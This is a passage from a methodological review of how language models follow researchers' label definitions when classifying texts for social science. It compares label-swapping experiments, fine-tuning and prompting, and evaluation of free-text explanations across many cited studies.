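The strongest evidence that these models can use definitions comes from tests with generic labels such as LABEL_1, which force a model to rely on the definitions. With these labels, He and colleagues' models scored a weighted F1 of 0.57 with the short definitions and 0.52 with the richest codebook. Their accuracy with the real names was about 0.61 and 0.62, respectively. When the prompt had labelled examples but no full definitions, they scored only 0.15 with the generic labels.

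Swapping the names lowered the scores to 0.11 with the short definitions and 0.08 with the richest codebook. In one case the altered codebook attached the name "aid" to the definition of a threat. A sentence in which North Korea threatened to shell a Christmas tree should therefore have been labeled "aid", but a model labeled it "threaten".

He and colleagues caution that the low scores on these two tests cannot be attributed specifically to models relying on familiar meanings, because the prompts also contained contradictory instructions. The tests renamed the entries but left the original names elsewhere in the prompt. In the swapped codebook, the definition of protest was labeled "mobilize", but the instructions at the top still gave "protest to request" as a case of "protest". A model that answered "protest" was therefore following one part of its prompt and disobeying another.

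Mishra and colleagues ran a similar test on the three datasets from *Codebook LLMs*. They gave every definition a new label and counted how many answers matched the new scheme and how many failed by matching the old one. The table shows percentages for 200 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | Random choice | Mistral-7B: new scheme | Mistral-7B: old scheme | Llama-3.3-70B: new scheme | Llama-3.3-70B: old scheme |
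|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 12.5 | 16.5 | 56.0 | 24.5 | 57.0 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 8.3 | 6.0 | 15.5 | 24.5 | 45.0 |
| Party manifestos | 2.0 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Mistral-7B followed the new definitions about as often as random labelling would. A larger test, with 1,000 texts per dataset and ten different rearrangements, gave similar figures of 11, 13 and 3 per cent. The model did not always fall back on the old scheme. On the Pakistan data, most of its answers matched neither scheme, so the new labels seem mainly to have disrupted its labelling.

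The caveat about leftover names probably applies here too, at least for Pakistan. Mishra and colleagues changed each entry's label but not its text, and the entries in the Pakistan codebook refer to labels by name. For example, the entry for assassination explains why the murder of an imam is an assassination, and it would still have said so under the heading "riot".

A sensible coder who found the definitions of "rally" and "march" swapped might well suspect a misprint and use the words normally. None of these three studies gave the altered codebooks to human coders, so nobody knows how many people would have passed. The tests show that a familiar name can override a written definition in these models, but not that a model would ignore a definition that differs from ordinary usage in a small, plausible way, as most experts' definitions do.

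The fine-tuning results are less open to this objection because they compare a model with itself on the same altered codebooks. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset's original labels. Under the altered codebooks, fine-tuning raised agreement with the original labels in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Agreement with the new definitions fell for both models on US protests and clearly rose in only one case, by 2 points. The improvement that Halterman and Keith found on the Pakistan data, from 0.53 to 0.82, may therefore reflect the model learning how the original coders labelled such reports, without getting better at applying a codebook. If a researcher revises the definitions after training, the model may well keep using the old ones.

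Labelled examples in the prompt also had a strong effect. When Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B an altered codebook along with similar texts that still had their old labels, its F1 against the new scheme was about 0.02. When they relabelled those texts to match the new definitions, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. Anyone who changes a definition should therefore relabel the examples too.

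### Larger models

Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definitions more often than the smaller Mistral-7B on two of the three datasets, but even there it followed the old definitions about twice as often as the new ones. On the third dataset, the manifestos, it never followed the new definitions. The comparison used only one rearrangement of the labels.

GPT-4 also kept to the familiar meanings of labels. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped the definitions on several tasks and scored the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct definitions and an average of 0.74 with swapped ones. The scores appear to measure agreement with the original labels. If so, a model that followed the swapped definitions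 exactly would have scored below zero. On hate speech, where the boundaries are less obvious, GPT-4's score fell further, from 0.42 to 0.27. When the definitions for the sentence task were plainly false, GPT-4 declined to answer, which is more useful than a label to a researcher whose codebook contains a mistake. None of the three smaller models declined.

More realistic changes to a definition do affect how models label text. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models, the largest of them DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, on collections of online comments that each define toxicity differently. Adding the official definition, labelled examples or both corrected 34.8 per cent of the errors that models made when given only the name of the task. Some of the remaining errors may have been faults in the gold labels, which no definition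 should correct. Giving a model the definition from a different collection changed its labels but did not lower its stated confidence, so a researcher could not have used that confidence to detect the mismatch.

Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a comment toxic. Within a given collection, models whose explanations were closer to the official definition tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41. This would be expected if prompts only partly change a model's existing idea of a concept. Comparing explanations with the official definition also gives researchers an easy way to compare models before they have any gold labels.

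The Pakistan codebook applies the assassination label when someone finds a body with bullet wounds, even if there is no sign that the killer chose that victim. Its entry for "other" mostly describes what does not belong elsewhere. Tai and Li rewrote both entries, as a working researcher would, and the new assassination entry required evidence that the killer had singled out the victim. On 1,045 new reports, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "other" and from 0.73 to 0.77 for riots, although the riots entry had not changed. The same rewording helped Gemma-4-31B, a newer model. In a second codebook, however, a revision based on Gemma's mistakes improved Gemma's labels for the category it targeted and made Llama's worse.

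None of the studies described here ran the swapping, reordering or elephant tests on the leading models of 2026. The evidence that models rely more on a label's name than on its definition is therefore strong only for small open models. For larger models, the only evidence is a single rearrangement tested on a 70-billion-parameter model and some results from GPT-4, which is several generations old. Newer models agree well with human coders on the Pakistan data, but agreement alone doesn't show whether they follow the definitions.

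### When the codebook is incomplete

A model that followed its instructions perfectly would still reproduce any omissions in them. *What is a protest anyway?*, by Halterman and Keith, uses a simulation of 10,000 news reports to show how much this can distort results. The hypothetical researcher wants to know how peaceful protests affect a later outcome, such as the vote against the government. In the simulation, a peaceful protest raises the outcome by 1 and a violent event lowers it by 5, but the codebook doesn't mention violence, so coders who apply it faithfully label both as protests.

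Under the simulation's settings, about 14 per cent of the reports describe peaceful protests and 5 per cent describe violent events. Violent events thus make up 25.7 per cent of everything labelled a protest, and the apparent effect of a protest is

(0.743 × 1) + (0.257 × −5) = −0.54

The researcher would conclude that peaceful protest lowers the vote against the government, when it raises it. A more accurate model would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Design-based supervised learning doesn't help either, because the experts used the same codebook.

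Halterman and Keith argue that language models make it easier for researchers to leave a concept undefined. Human coders in a pilot round ask whether strikes count, or how many people make a protest, and their questions force the researcher to decide. A model will return a plausible label for every text even if the prompt contains only the word "protest". The researcher therefore has to write the definition first. Halterman and Keith suggest that if the definition is complete, two experts working separately with only the codebook should agree almost perfectly.

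Published codebooks can fall well short of that. Tai and Li describe Hunter's codebook for identifying statements in which European politicians claim credit for summit results. Hunter's coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and codebook refinement. Independent coders who had only the published version reached about 0.43. As with the implicit hate categories, the trained coders had apparently learned things that were missing from the codebook, which is all a model has.

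## Whether missing domain knowledge explains the failures

An incomplete codebook leaves a model without knowledge that trained coders have, which could explain many of the low scores on expert categories. But these tasks also tend to be difficult in other ways, any of which could lower a score even if the model fully understood the expert's definition.

Each explanation makes its own prediction.

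| Possible cause of failure | What should happen if it is the cause |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the expert's definition | It fails even on short texts with two labels and reliable coders, and improves after training on labelled examples |
| There are too many labels | It does better when a yes-or-no question about each label replaces the full list |
| The texts are long or conversational | Within a single task, it does worse on the longer texts |
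| The text omits a fact or some context | It does better once the prompt supplies the fact or the earlier messages |
| The gold labels are noisy | Trained people disagree on the same texts, and training cannot lift a model past a low ceiling |

Few researchers have designed studies to run these tests, but several have compared tasks that differ in the relevant ways. Their results suggest that neither the number of labels nor the length of the text is a general explanation for the failures. The effects of missing definitions, missing facts and noisy labels are harder to distinguish from one another.

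### Seventy kinds of folktale

Cultural analytics is the computational study of culture, including literature. In *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected ten English datasets from earlier research in this and related fields. They prompted GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B with a description of each task and ten labelled examples. For comparison, they trained four models on each dataset, from a simple regression on word counts to a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The table gives accuracy for nine of the tasks and the median length of their texts, counting both words and punctuation marks.

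| Task | Labels | Length | Most common label every time | Best prompted model | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of folktale | 70 | 674 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Machines described as alive | 2 | 41 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Genre of fiction | 5 | 485 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Stream of consciousness | 2 | 246 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Characters' emotions | 8 | 68 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
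| Narrative or not | 2 | 127 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Technological strangeness | 2 | 17 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Haiku or other poem | 2 | 85 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Recalled, imagined or retold story | 3 | 278 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o identified 84 per cent of the folktales correctly. This task would have had the lowest score if long texts and long lists of labels caused the failures. The labels come from the Aarne–Thompson–Uther index, a catalogue of tale types compiled by folklorists. In type 982, for example, an old man who has given all his property to his children deceives them by pretending to have money. The index is as much an expert taxonomy as the categories of implicit hate. Models probably do better with it because it is old and widely published, so they can learn it from ordinary training data.

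GPT-4o's lead over the trained models is less impressive than it looks. Those models had only 328 tales to learn from, fewer than five per type, and the larger ones read at most the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each. GPT-4o may also have seen the answers, since anyone can find a tale's type number by searching the web for a sentence from it. To check for memorised texts, Bamman and colleagues hid the five least predictable words in each tale and asked GPT-4o to fill them in. It recovered at least four of the five in 12 per cent of the tales, but it classified those tales no better than the rest. The test cannot show whether a model has memorised a tale's label along with its text, and Bamman and colleagues doubt that any test could distinguish memorising the labels from understanding the task.

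The technological strangeness task is at the other extreme. It involves labeling whether a sentence from fiction introduces or describes new technology. The task has two labels and a median length of 17 words, yet GPT-4o reached only 0.56, about what it would have scored by giving the same answer every time. A regression on word counts, trained on 609 sentences, reached 0.81. In one sentence labeled strange, a commander tells his remaining ships to take up a formation and attack the enemy's base. Many readers would see no new technology there. The label evidently covers more than its description suggests, and a model has to learn this from examples. Still, Mixtral reached 0.76 with the same description and the same number of examples, so the information in the prompt can't be the only reason GPT-4o failed.

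Bamman and colleagues conclude that prompting works for established concepts but does worse than training for concepts that researchers have only recently constructed. Their tenth task, estimating how much time passes in a passage of fiction, shows that a new concept need not involve unfamiliar words. Every model's training data mentions seconds and hours, but it doesn't show how the original readers estimated the time that passes in a scene. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4o's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the readers' estimates. With ten examples the correlation was 0.51, and the best trained model reached 0.78 on the final test.

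These comparisons are between tasks, so length could still matter within a task. GPT-4 did do worse on long news articles in the study by Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg. Bamman and colleagues also did not test conversations, but Ziems and colleagues did in their empathy task. A small trained classifier scored twice as high as the best prompted model on the same exchanges of messages, so the conversations must have contained much of what a coder needed.

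### When the hardest task favours the larger models

A cruder explanation is that models do worse as tasks get harder. *Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis* (Puschmann and Meyer, 2026) tested three tasks of rising difficulty on German news, using 36,320 human coding decisions. The first was to decide whether an article was political, and the second was to decide whether it concerned a given issue, such as inflation or the war in Ukraine. The third was to judge whether a paragraph supported, opposed or was neutral towards a climate protest movement, a national speed limit or compulsory heat pumps.

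They prompted GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B, and compared them with two much smaller models. One was a classifier fine-tuned for each task, and the other could sort texts into new categories without training on the task. The table shows the models' agreement with the human labels (kappa) and the coders' agreement with each other (alpha).

| Task | Coders with each other | Best large model | Small model, fine-tuned | Small model, no task training |
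|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political or not | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Issue present or not | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Stance | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

All the models did worst on stance, but the large models' scores dropped much less than the others'. From the first task to the third, kappa fell by 0.13 for the best large model and by 0.38 for the fine-tuned classifier. On the two easier tasks, a researcher would have gained nothing by using a large model instead of the small classifier, which needs a tiny fraction of the energy.

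Stance was hard to code because journalists seldom take sides openly, so a coder has to judge whether a paragraph leans one way from the people it quotes. But the labels are ordinary words, and the prompt spelled out the less obvious rules, such as that a position counts if it belongs to someone quoted in the text, and that merely reporting a decision is not support for it. So a task can be difficult for people without requiring knowledge that a large model lacks. The technological strangeness task is the reverse, since any reader can follow the sentences.

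The size of the gap on stance is uncertain. Puschmann and Meyer had 944 texts for the first task but only 264 for the third, which was stance. If they used four-fifths of the texts for training in both tasks, the small classifier learned stance from about 210 paragraphs, compared with 755 articles for the first task. More examples might have closed some of the gap.

Noisy labels probably explain part of the general drop. Puschmann and Meyer scored the models on the first two tasks using only texts where all the coders agreed. For the stance task, they also kept paragraphs the coders disagreed on and used the majority's label, so even a perfect reader would have lost points on some of them.

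### What an insult is aimed at

Two studies of evaluative language come closer to isolating a definition, because in both the correct label depends on what the writer or speaker is evaluating. *A Comparison of Human and ChatGPT Classification Performance* (Green, Shea and colleagues, 2025) used 560 YouTube and Twitter comments objecting to something another user had posted. An earlier project had sorted these objections into seven tactics. An "ad hominem" comment applies an accusatory label to the other user, such as calling them dimwitted, while a "content threat" applies one to what that user wrote, such as calling their claim dimwitted.

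In the earlier project, each crowd worker had trained on a single tactic and answered yes or no for each comment. Green and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar task, providing the definition of one tactic at a time. The table compares GPT-4's F1 with the agreement among crowd workers who had passed a quiz.

| Tactic | Alpha among crowd workers | GPT-4's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Space control | 0.78 | 0.63 |
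| Content threat | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Self control | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Physical threat | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Ad hominem | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Logical disqualification | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Moral corruption | 0.56 | 0.37 |

Noisy labels could explain the last two rows, where people also agreed least, but not content threat, which people identified consistently. Length and the number of labels are also poor explanations, because the comments were short and the question had two possible answers. GPT-4 found 64 of the 87 content threats, but its precision of 0.17 implies that it gave this label to about 370 of the 560 comments. Many of those comments were attacks on a person.

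The name "content threat" may have misled GPT-4, since in everyday English a threat is a warning of harm. GPT-4 also chose this label for a comment that told someone to shut up and go away and mentioned murder and crime rates. Green and colleagues suspect that it reacted to the alarming words. This looks like the preference for familiar meanings that Halterman and Keith found in smaller models.

But supplying the definition did not solve the problem. Green and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose among all seven tactics, with an example of each. When the prompt gave only the tactics' names, its F1 for content threat was 0.41. When the prompt gave definitions instead, F1 fell to 0.14, and GPT-4 found only seven of the 87 instances. Definitions did help with four of the other tactics. GPT-4 either needed more than a sentence to learn this distinction or could not reliably tell what an accusation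 was aimed at, and the study cannot show which.

Asking about one tactic at a time did not help much either. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.91 for physical threats when it chose from the seven tactic names, but it found none when the prompt asked only about physical threats. The comparison is imperfect because the yes-or-no prompt gave no examples. Still, the model could clearly recognise physical threats, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why it missed them all.

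Other errors in the study did come from missing facts. One comment was "Let's go Brandon", a coded insult to Joe Biden that became popular in 2021. When asked for its reasons, GPT-4 answered that the writer seemed to be cheering for someone called Brandon. It also missed insults made with clown and sheep emojis. A note explaining the phrase or the emojis might have corrected these mistakes, but a better definition of "ad hominem" would not have.

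Some context was also missing because the data did not include the posts people were replying to. Those posts might have made it clearer whether an accusation was about a person or a claim. If the crowd workers also saw only the replies, their high agreement on content threat suggests that the replies were usually enough.

### Students, a specialist and three models

Models do not always do worse on fine distinctions like these. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim et al., 2026) studied transcripts of TED talks using appraisal theory, a linguistic framework for describing evaluation. A coder first decides whether a sentence is evaluative and, if so, assigns one or more of three labels: Affect (the speaker's feelings), Judgement (of people's character or behaviour) and Appreciation (of things and events).

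The human coders were 24 linguistics undergraduates, who had practised for a semester, and a senior researcher, whose labels for 440 sentences were the gold standard. The table gives average alphas.

| Coders | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students with the researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
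| Qwen3 30B with the researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with the researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large with the researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

All three models agreed with the specialist more than the students did on every category. The gap was largest on Affect for Qwen and Llama, and on Judgement for Mistral. The comparison is slightly inexact because the students' figure measures agreement among three people, the two students and the specialist. Correcting for this would change little, because the students agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the specialist.

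None of these figures is high, and the instructions and gold labels are at least as plausible a cause as missing knowledge. When a speaker mentioned a bunch of people who didn't really like the music, one student labelled the sentence Affect and another Judgement. Imamovic and colleagues choose Judgement, because only the speaker's own feelings count as Affect and the speaker is assessing the people. Many readers would find Affect just as natural. The guidelines did not say whether to label what a sentence states openly or what it implies, and in long sentences students sometimes labelled different clauses. The students were not native English speakers and had little chance to discuss their disagreements. Because there was only one specialist, we also can't know how closely two specialists would have agreed.

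The models recognised 84 to 90 per cent of the Affect sentences but only 16 to 22 per cent of the Judgement sentences, many of which they labelled Affect. Affect covers feelings, the most familiar of the three ideas, so this error resembles the overuse of "stereotype" for implicit hate. Imamovic and colleagues also suggest that uneven numbers of each label contributed.

### Training as a test of cause

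Training on labelled examples is another way to test whether a model lacked the right definition. If a model fails with only a short definition but succeeds after training on several hundred labelled texts, the texts must have contained what it needed, so missing context or noisy labels cannot be the whole explanation. A plausible explanation is that the model had the ability and lacked only the experts' definition. This is consistent with the results on implicit hate and empathy, where fine-tuned classifiers did much better than prompted models, and with the gain Halterman and Keith found from fine-tuning on the Pakistan data.

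Møller and Aiello (2024), in *Prompt Refinement or Fine-tuning?*, compared prompting two small open models with training them on 23 tasks, including humour, hate speech, emotion and politeness. The table shows the average accuracy of the newer model, Llama-3 8B.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.547 |
| Label descriptions written by GPT-4 | 0.571 |
| The same descriptions plus passages retrieved from the training data | 0.508 |
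| Fine-tuning on the task | 0.697 |
| Fine-tuning on 44 tasks together | 0.750 |

Fine-tuning on the task beat the basic instructions on 19 of the 23 tasks. The descriptions helped far less, perhaps because GPT-4 wrote them from the instructions and the label names. They could give the usual meaning of "sarcasm" or "offensive", but they lacked the information in the training examples about how a particular dataset's coders had applied those labels.

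Improvement after training is weaker evidence of missing domain knowledge than it seems, because the training examples also showed the models how often each label occurs. Llama-3's accuracy rose from 0.366 to 0.945 on judging whether a player in a game of deception believed another player's message. The older Llama-2 also scored exactly 0.945 after fine-tuning, which suggests that both models had learned to give the most common answer every time. A similar gain on stereotypes, from 0.329 to 0.887, may partly reflect the model learning how often the label occurs. Møller and Aiello report only accuracy, not macro-F1, which would have revealed this.

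The haiku task of Bamman and colleagues is another reason for caution about blaming failures on missing domain knowledge. The haiku is among the best-known forms of poetry, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have scored below the best trained model (0.79 against 0.99) because it lacked a definition. Two similar trained models, BERT and RoBERTa, scored 0.78 and 0.99. RoBERTa's input normally preserves line breaks, unlike BERT's, so RoBERTa may have learned how the haiku and the other poems were laid out on the page. That would be little evidence that it understands the form.

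The labels in the story task did not depend on an expert definition. Crowd workers wrote about something that had happened to them, retold the same event two or three months later, or made up a story on a topic taken from someone else's story. The label records which of these they did, so nobody had to assign it by reading. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B scored about the same as always guessing the most common label, and Mixtral scored lower. A fine-tuned model reached 0.68, so the stories must contain signs of how they were produced. No codebook could have listed these signs in advance, but a model can learn such statistical patterns through training even if no expert has described them.

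When training fails, the reason can be equally unclear. Imamovic and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 60 per cent of their specialist's labels, or about 264 sentences. Its F1 for detecting evaluative sentences rose from 0.69 to 0.77, but its average F1 on the three categories fell from 0.52 to 0.30, and its F1 for Affect fell from 0.74 to 0.17. This doesn't show that the model can't learn the distinctions, because the category training used only the evaluative sentences, which left fewer examples, and the fine-tuned model could give several labels, whereas the prompted model was scored on the assumption of a single label. In Møller and Aiello's study, Llama-3's accuracy on humour fell from 0.765 to 0.442 after fine-tuning on that task, but rose to 0.904 after training on all the tasks together.

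A score that stays low under every kind of training is more informative. One of the 23 tasks sorts short texts into 13 emotions. Llama-3 scored 0.179 with basic instructions, and no method raised its score above 0.353. The labels are everyday words, so a missing expert definition is not the obvious explanation. Møller and Aiello attribute the low scores to the number of labels and the difficulty of detecting such emotions from text. The folktale results make it doubtful that the number of labels is a sufficient explanation, although the emotions may overlap more than the tale types do. Noisy gold labels would also keep scores low, and so would feelings that the writers never expressed. Deciding between these explanations would require a second round of careful human coding.

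### How many examples, and in which language

General comparisons of prompting with training disagree partly because they use different numbers of examples. *Instruction Tuning Vs. In-Context Learning* (2024) tested models with only a few labelled texts and found that, on most of its social science tasks, putting those texts in the prompt worked better than training on them. Prompts with examples also generally beat fine-tuning in *Optimizing Social Media Annotation of HPV Vaccine Skepticism and Misinformation* (2024), a study of stance in tweets about the vaccine. With larger training sets, fine-tuning often does better. *Rethinking Scale* (2024) reports that fine-tuned small open models could equal or beat ChatGPT-4.

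Model size also matters. *Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2025), published in *Sociological Methods & Research*, compares ten models on stance detection, ranging from tens of millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. The largest generally predicted best, even with few or no examples, while fine-tuned small models came close at a low cost. On complex versions of the task, open models trained on both instructions and examples rivalled the best commercial ones. The large models' need for so few examples is consistent with the idea that they have already learned what support and opposition mean. The paper does not test whether they would need so few for a concept that an expert had just invented.

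Some training methods teach a model about the subject rather than a coder's definition. In *Stay Tuned*, a study of tweets about the 2020 presidential candidates, one method assumed that members of Congress held their party's views and used those views as training labels, so nobody had to read the tweets to label them. A model trained on these labels could learn how each party talks about a candidate, which is closer to factual knowledge of American politics than to a codebook rule. In the study, fine-tuning in general improved stance detection more than elaborate prompts did.

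Most of this evidence is in English, and a model might know less about a concept, or about local events, in a language with less training text. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, tested small open models on ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. Fine-tuning consistently beat prompting, and fine-tuned models often did better than larger models that were only prompted. Prompts written like a codebook, with definitions, explicit rules and borderline cases, were generally the most accurate, and often beat prompts that told the model to reason step by step. This suggests that the models needed explicit rules more than step-by-step reasoning, though even the most detailed rules did not make up for the lack of fine-tuning.

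Choucair and colleagues also report, in preliminary results, that fine-tuning improved stance detection across election campaigns in Brazil, Denmark, Peru and Australia. It is not possible to tell from either study how much of a low score is due to the language itself. Maggini and colleagues tested the detection of harmful tweets on different tweets in Arabic, Bulgarian and English, and the share of harmful tweets differed between languages. Only about ten of the 325 tweets in the Bulgarian test set are harmful, so two or three mistakes could make a model look much worse in Bulgarian than in English.

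## Tasks that ask for explanation or reasoning

When a model has to explain what a hateful post implies, many different sentences would be good answers, so a program can't score the explanation by comparing it with a gold label, as it can in a labelling task. Researchers therefore ask experts to rate or rank the answers, or they set questions that a program can check, such as how many tweets in a collection are angry. Experts can reward good writing as much as good analysis, and checkable questions may cover only part of what a social scientist wants to know.

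### Explaining what a post implies

In five of the tasks set by Ziems and colleagues, the model writes free text. In one, it reads an offensive remark and writes what the remark implies. For example, the remark that standards shouldn't be lowered just to hire more women implies that women are less qualified. The results, like the labelling scores, are out of date, but such answers are still difficult to score.

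For each task, one hired expert rated between 100 and 400 texts for faithfulness to the source and the task, relevance, coherence and fluency, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The expert did not know who or what had written the texts. On three tasks, GPT-3.5's texts were on average more faithful, coherent and fluent than the human-written references supplied with the datasets. On the other two, the older davinci-003 matched the references.

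The researchers themselves also ranked texts, again blind, because crowd workers had been too inconsistent in a pilot. A model's text counted as better than the reference only if both researchers who ranked it preferred it. The table shows how often this happened for the best prompted model and for T5-base, a small model fine-tuned on each task.

| What the model writes | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned T5 |
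|---|---|---|
| What triggered a given emotion in a Reddit post about COVID-19 | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| What a hateful post implies about a group | 65.9% | 16.5% |
| A more hopeful version of a negative post | 56.1% | 45.0% |
| Why a figurative sentence agrees with or contradicts a literal one | 51.5% | 4.6% |
| What the writer of a misleading headline wants readers to believe | 38.9% | 31.2% |

On most of the labelling tasks, the fine-tuned baseline had beaten the prompted models. Here it lost on all five.

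Ziems and colleagues treat 50 per cent as parity with people, but they describe the figures as shares of all comparisons. If these include comparisons on which the two researchers disagreed, a model could equal the references and still score below 50 per cent. This may partly explain why the researchers preferred GPT-3.5's explanations for the headlines in only 27.8 per cent of comparisons, even though the hired expert rated them above the references on average. The two methods also measured different things, since the ratings covered several qualities and the rankings were mainly about accuracy.

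### Why overlap scores failed

Ziems and colleagues first tried three automatic scores that compare a model's text with the human reference. BLEU counts shared words and phrases, while BERTScore and BLEURT use language models to estimate similarity of meaning. BLEURT scores indicated no overlap in meaning for texts that looked good on inspection. BLEU and BERTScore showed no pattern that matched the researchers' own judgements of the models.

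One headline in the data claimed that wearing a face mask could cause Legionnaires' disease. The human-written reference was that masks are dangerous and people shouldn't wear them. A model that wrote "face coverings do more harm than good" would have the right idea but share almost no words with the reference, while a model that wrote that masks are not dangerous and people should wear them would share most of the words but mean the opposite.

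Scores based on meaning should handle such cases better, but they still treat the human-written reference as the ideal answer. A model's explanation can therefore lose points for differing from the reference even when it is better.

### Good explanations and wrong labels

A model that explains a post well may still put it in the wrong category. GPT-3.5 did well at stating what hateful posts imply, yet it overused the stereotype label when sorting such posts into the six categories of implicit hate. The comparison is loose because the posts came from different datasets, but the two tasks also require different things. A model has to understand the remark about hiring women to explain it, but to label it, the model must also know how an expert distinguishes a stereotype from inferiority language or a grievance.

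FLAN-UL2 came first at labelling misinformation and emotion, but Ziems and colleagues left the FLAN models out of the writing tests because they did not follow the instructions. Törnberg warned that even a model's explanation of its own label may be a rationalisation. Researchers therefore still have to check a model's labels to find out whether it can apply a category.

### Questions about images

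Multiple-choice questions avoid the need for raters. *HSSBench* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) contains 13,152 such questions, each with an image, on geography, economics, art, culture, history and the social sciences. Experts wrote some from textbooks, past exam papers and other sources. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped produce others, using a chain of programs that summarised documents, drafted questions and matched them to images. Another program sent back questions that could be answered without the image, and experts checked the rest. The questions are in the six official languages of the United Nations, and bilingual experts checked the machine translations.

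Kang and colleagues also removed the answer options from questions that still made sense without them. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly in English, both when it answered directly and when it reasoned step by step first.

| Model | Options, direct | Options, step by step | No options, direct | No options, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
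| GPT-4o | 46 | 47 | 20 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46 | 48 | 24 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45 | 43 | 25 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54 | 52 | 18 | 20 |

Human experts averaged 94 per cent when given answer options. Most models lost more than half their score without the options, and Kang and colleagues conclude that the options had narrowed the search for an answer. But the size of the drop is uncertain because the two sets of questions are not the same. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored higher without options in four of the six subjects, including the social sciences, where its score rose from 35 to 49 per cent. The questions that could be converted may have been easier for it, or the wrong options may have misled it.

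The scores also combine knowledge with image recognition. In one example, a model could answer questions about a style of handwriting called Business Penmanship but did not recognise the style in a picture. Accuracy rose noticeably when experts' written descriptions replaced the images, so the original scores understated the models' knowledge. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are little guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

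### Questions about a thousand posts

Social scientists usually want to know something about a whole collection of texts. In *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework*, Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave models between 10 and 1,000 tweets at once and asked 470 questions about them. The tweets came from eight existing datasets with gold labels for subjects such as sentiment, hate speech and stance, so a program could calculate the correct answers.

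The simplest questions were whether a collection contained any posts of a certain kind, such as negative ones. On datasets with one label per post, the commercial models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.89 on these questions. The average fell to 0.55 on questions about proportions, such as whether fewer than 30 per cent of posts were negative. Always giving the same answer would score about 0.33.

For questions that ask for a number, Shi and colleagues measure the error relative to the size of the collection:

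error = √ mean of [(correct number − model's number) / posts in the collection]²

The commercial models' error on counting questions averaged 0.26 on the single-label datasets, which is like being off by about 260 posts in a collection of 1,000. Across all the numerical questions on one hate speech dataset, GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok-4.1-Fast had errors of 0.31 and 0.34. A program that gave the same well-chosen number every time, regardless of the posts, would have had an error of 0.29.

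Performance fell as the collections grew. The smaller open models did much worse on yes-or-no questions when a collection had more than 500 posts. The commercial models and the largest open ones declined only slightly on these questions, but their numerical errors also rose.

These results are a lower bound on what models can do. To save money, Shi and colleagues used cheaper models, without their reasoning modes or any tools, and told them to give only the final answer. A model therefore had to classify and count hundreds of posts without writing out any intermediate steps. Pipal and colleagues had found that several models could still accurately label tweets for relevance with a thousand in the prompt, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in the counting. Researchers can avoid that difficulty by asking the model to label each post and using a program to count the labels. Any errors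 in the labels will still carry over into the count, which may need the corrections that Egami and colleagues developed.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Prompting or training can make models write out intermediate steps before answering. This has greatly improved results in mathematics. It also seems a natural way to fix failures on complicated codebooks, but most tests of it on text classification use everyday labels.

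*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with six reasoning strategies for labelling news topics, types of question, film reviews, irony and sarcasm. Simple step-by-step reasoning, or a vote among several chains of reasoning, typically raised the larger models' scores by 1 to 3 per cent. Some strategies used 10 to 100 times as much text. Gains tended to be larger for irony and sarcasm, where the intended meaning differs from the literal one. For one large model, step-by-step reasoning raised macro-F1 from 53.7 to 60.6 on sarcasm but only from 94.0 to 94.1 on film reviews.

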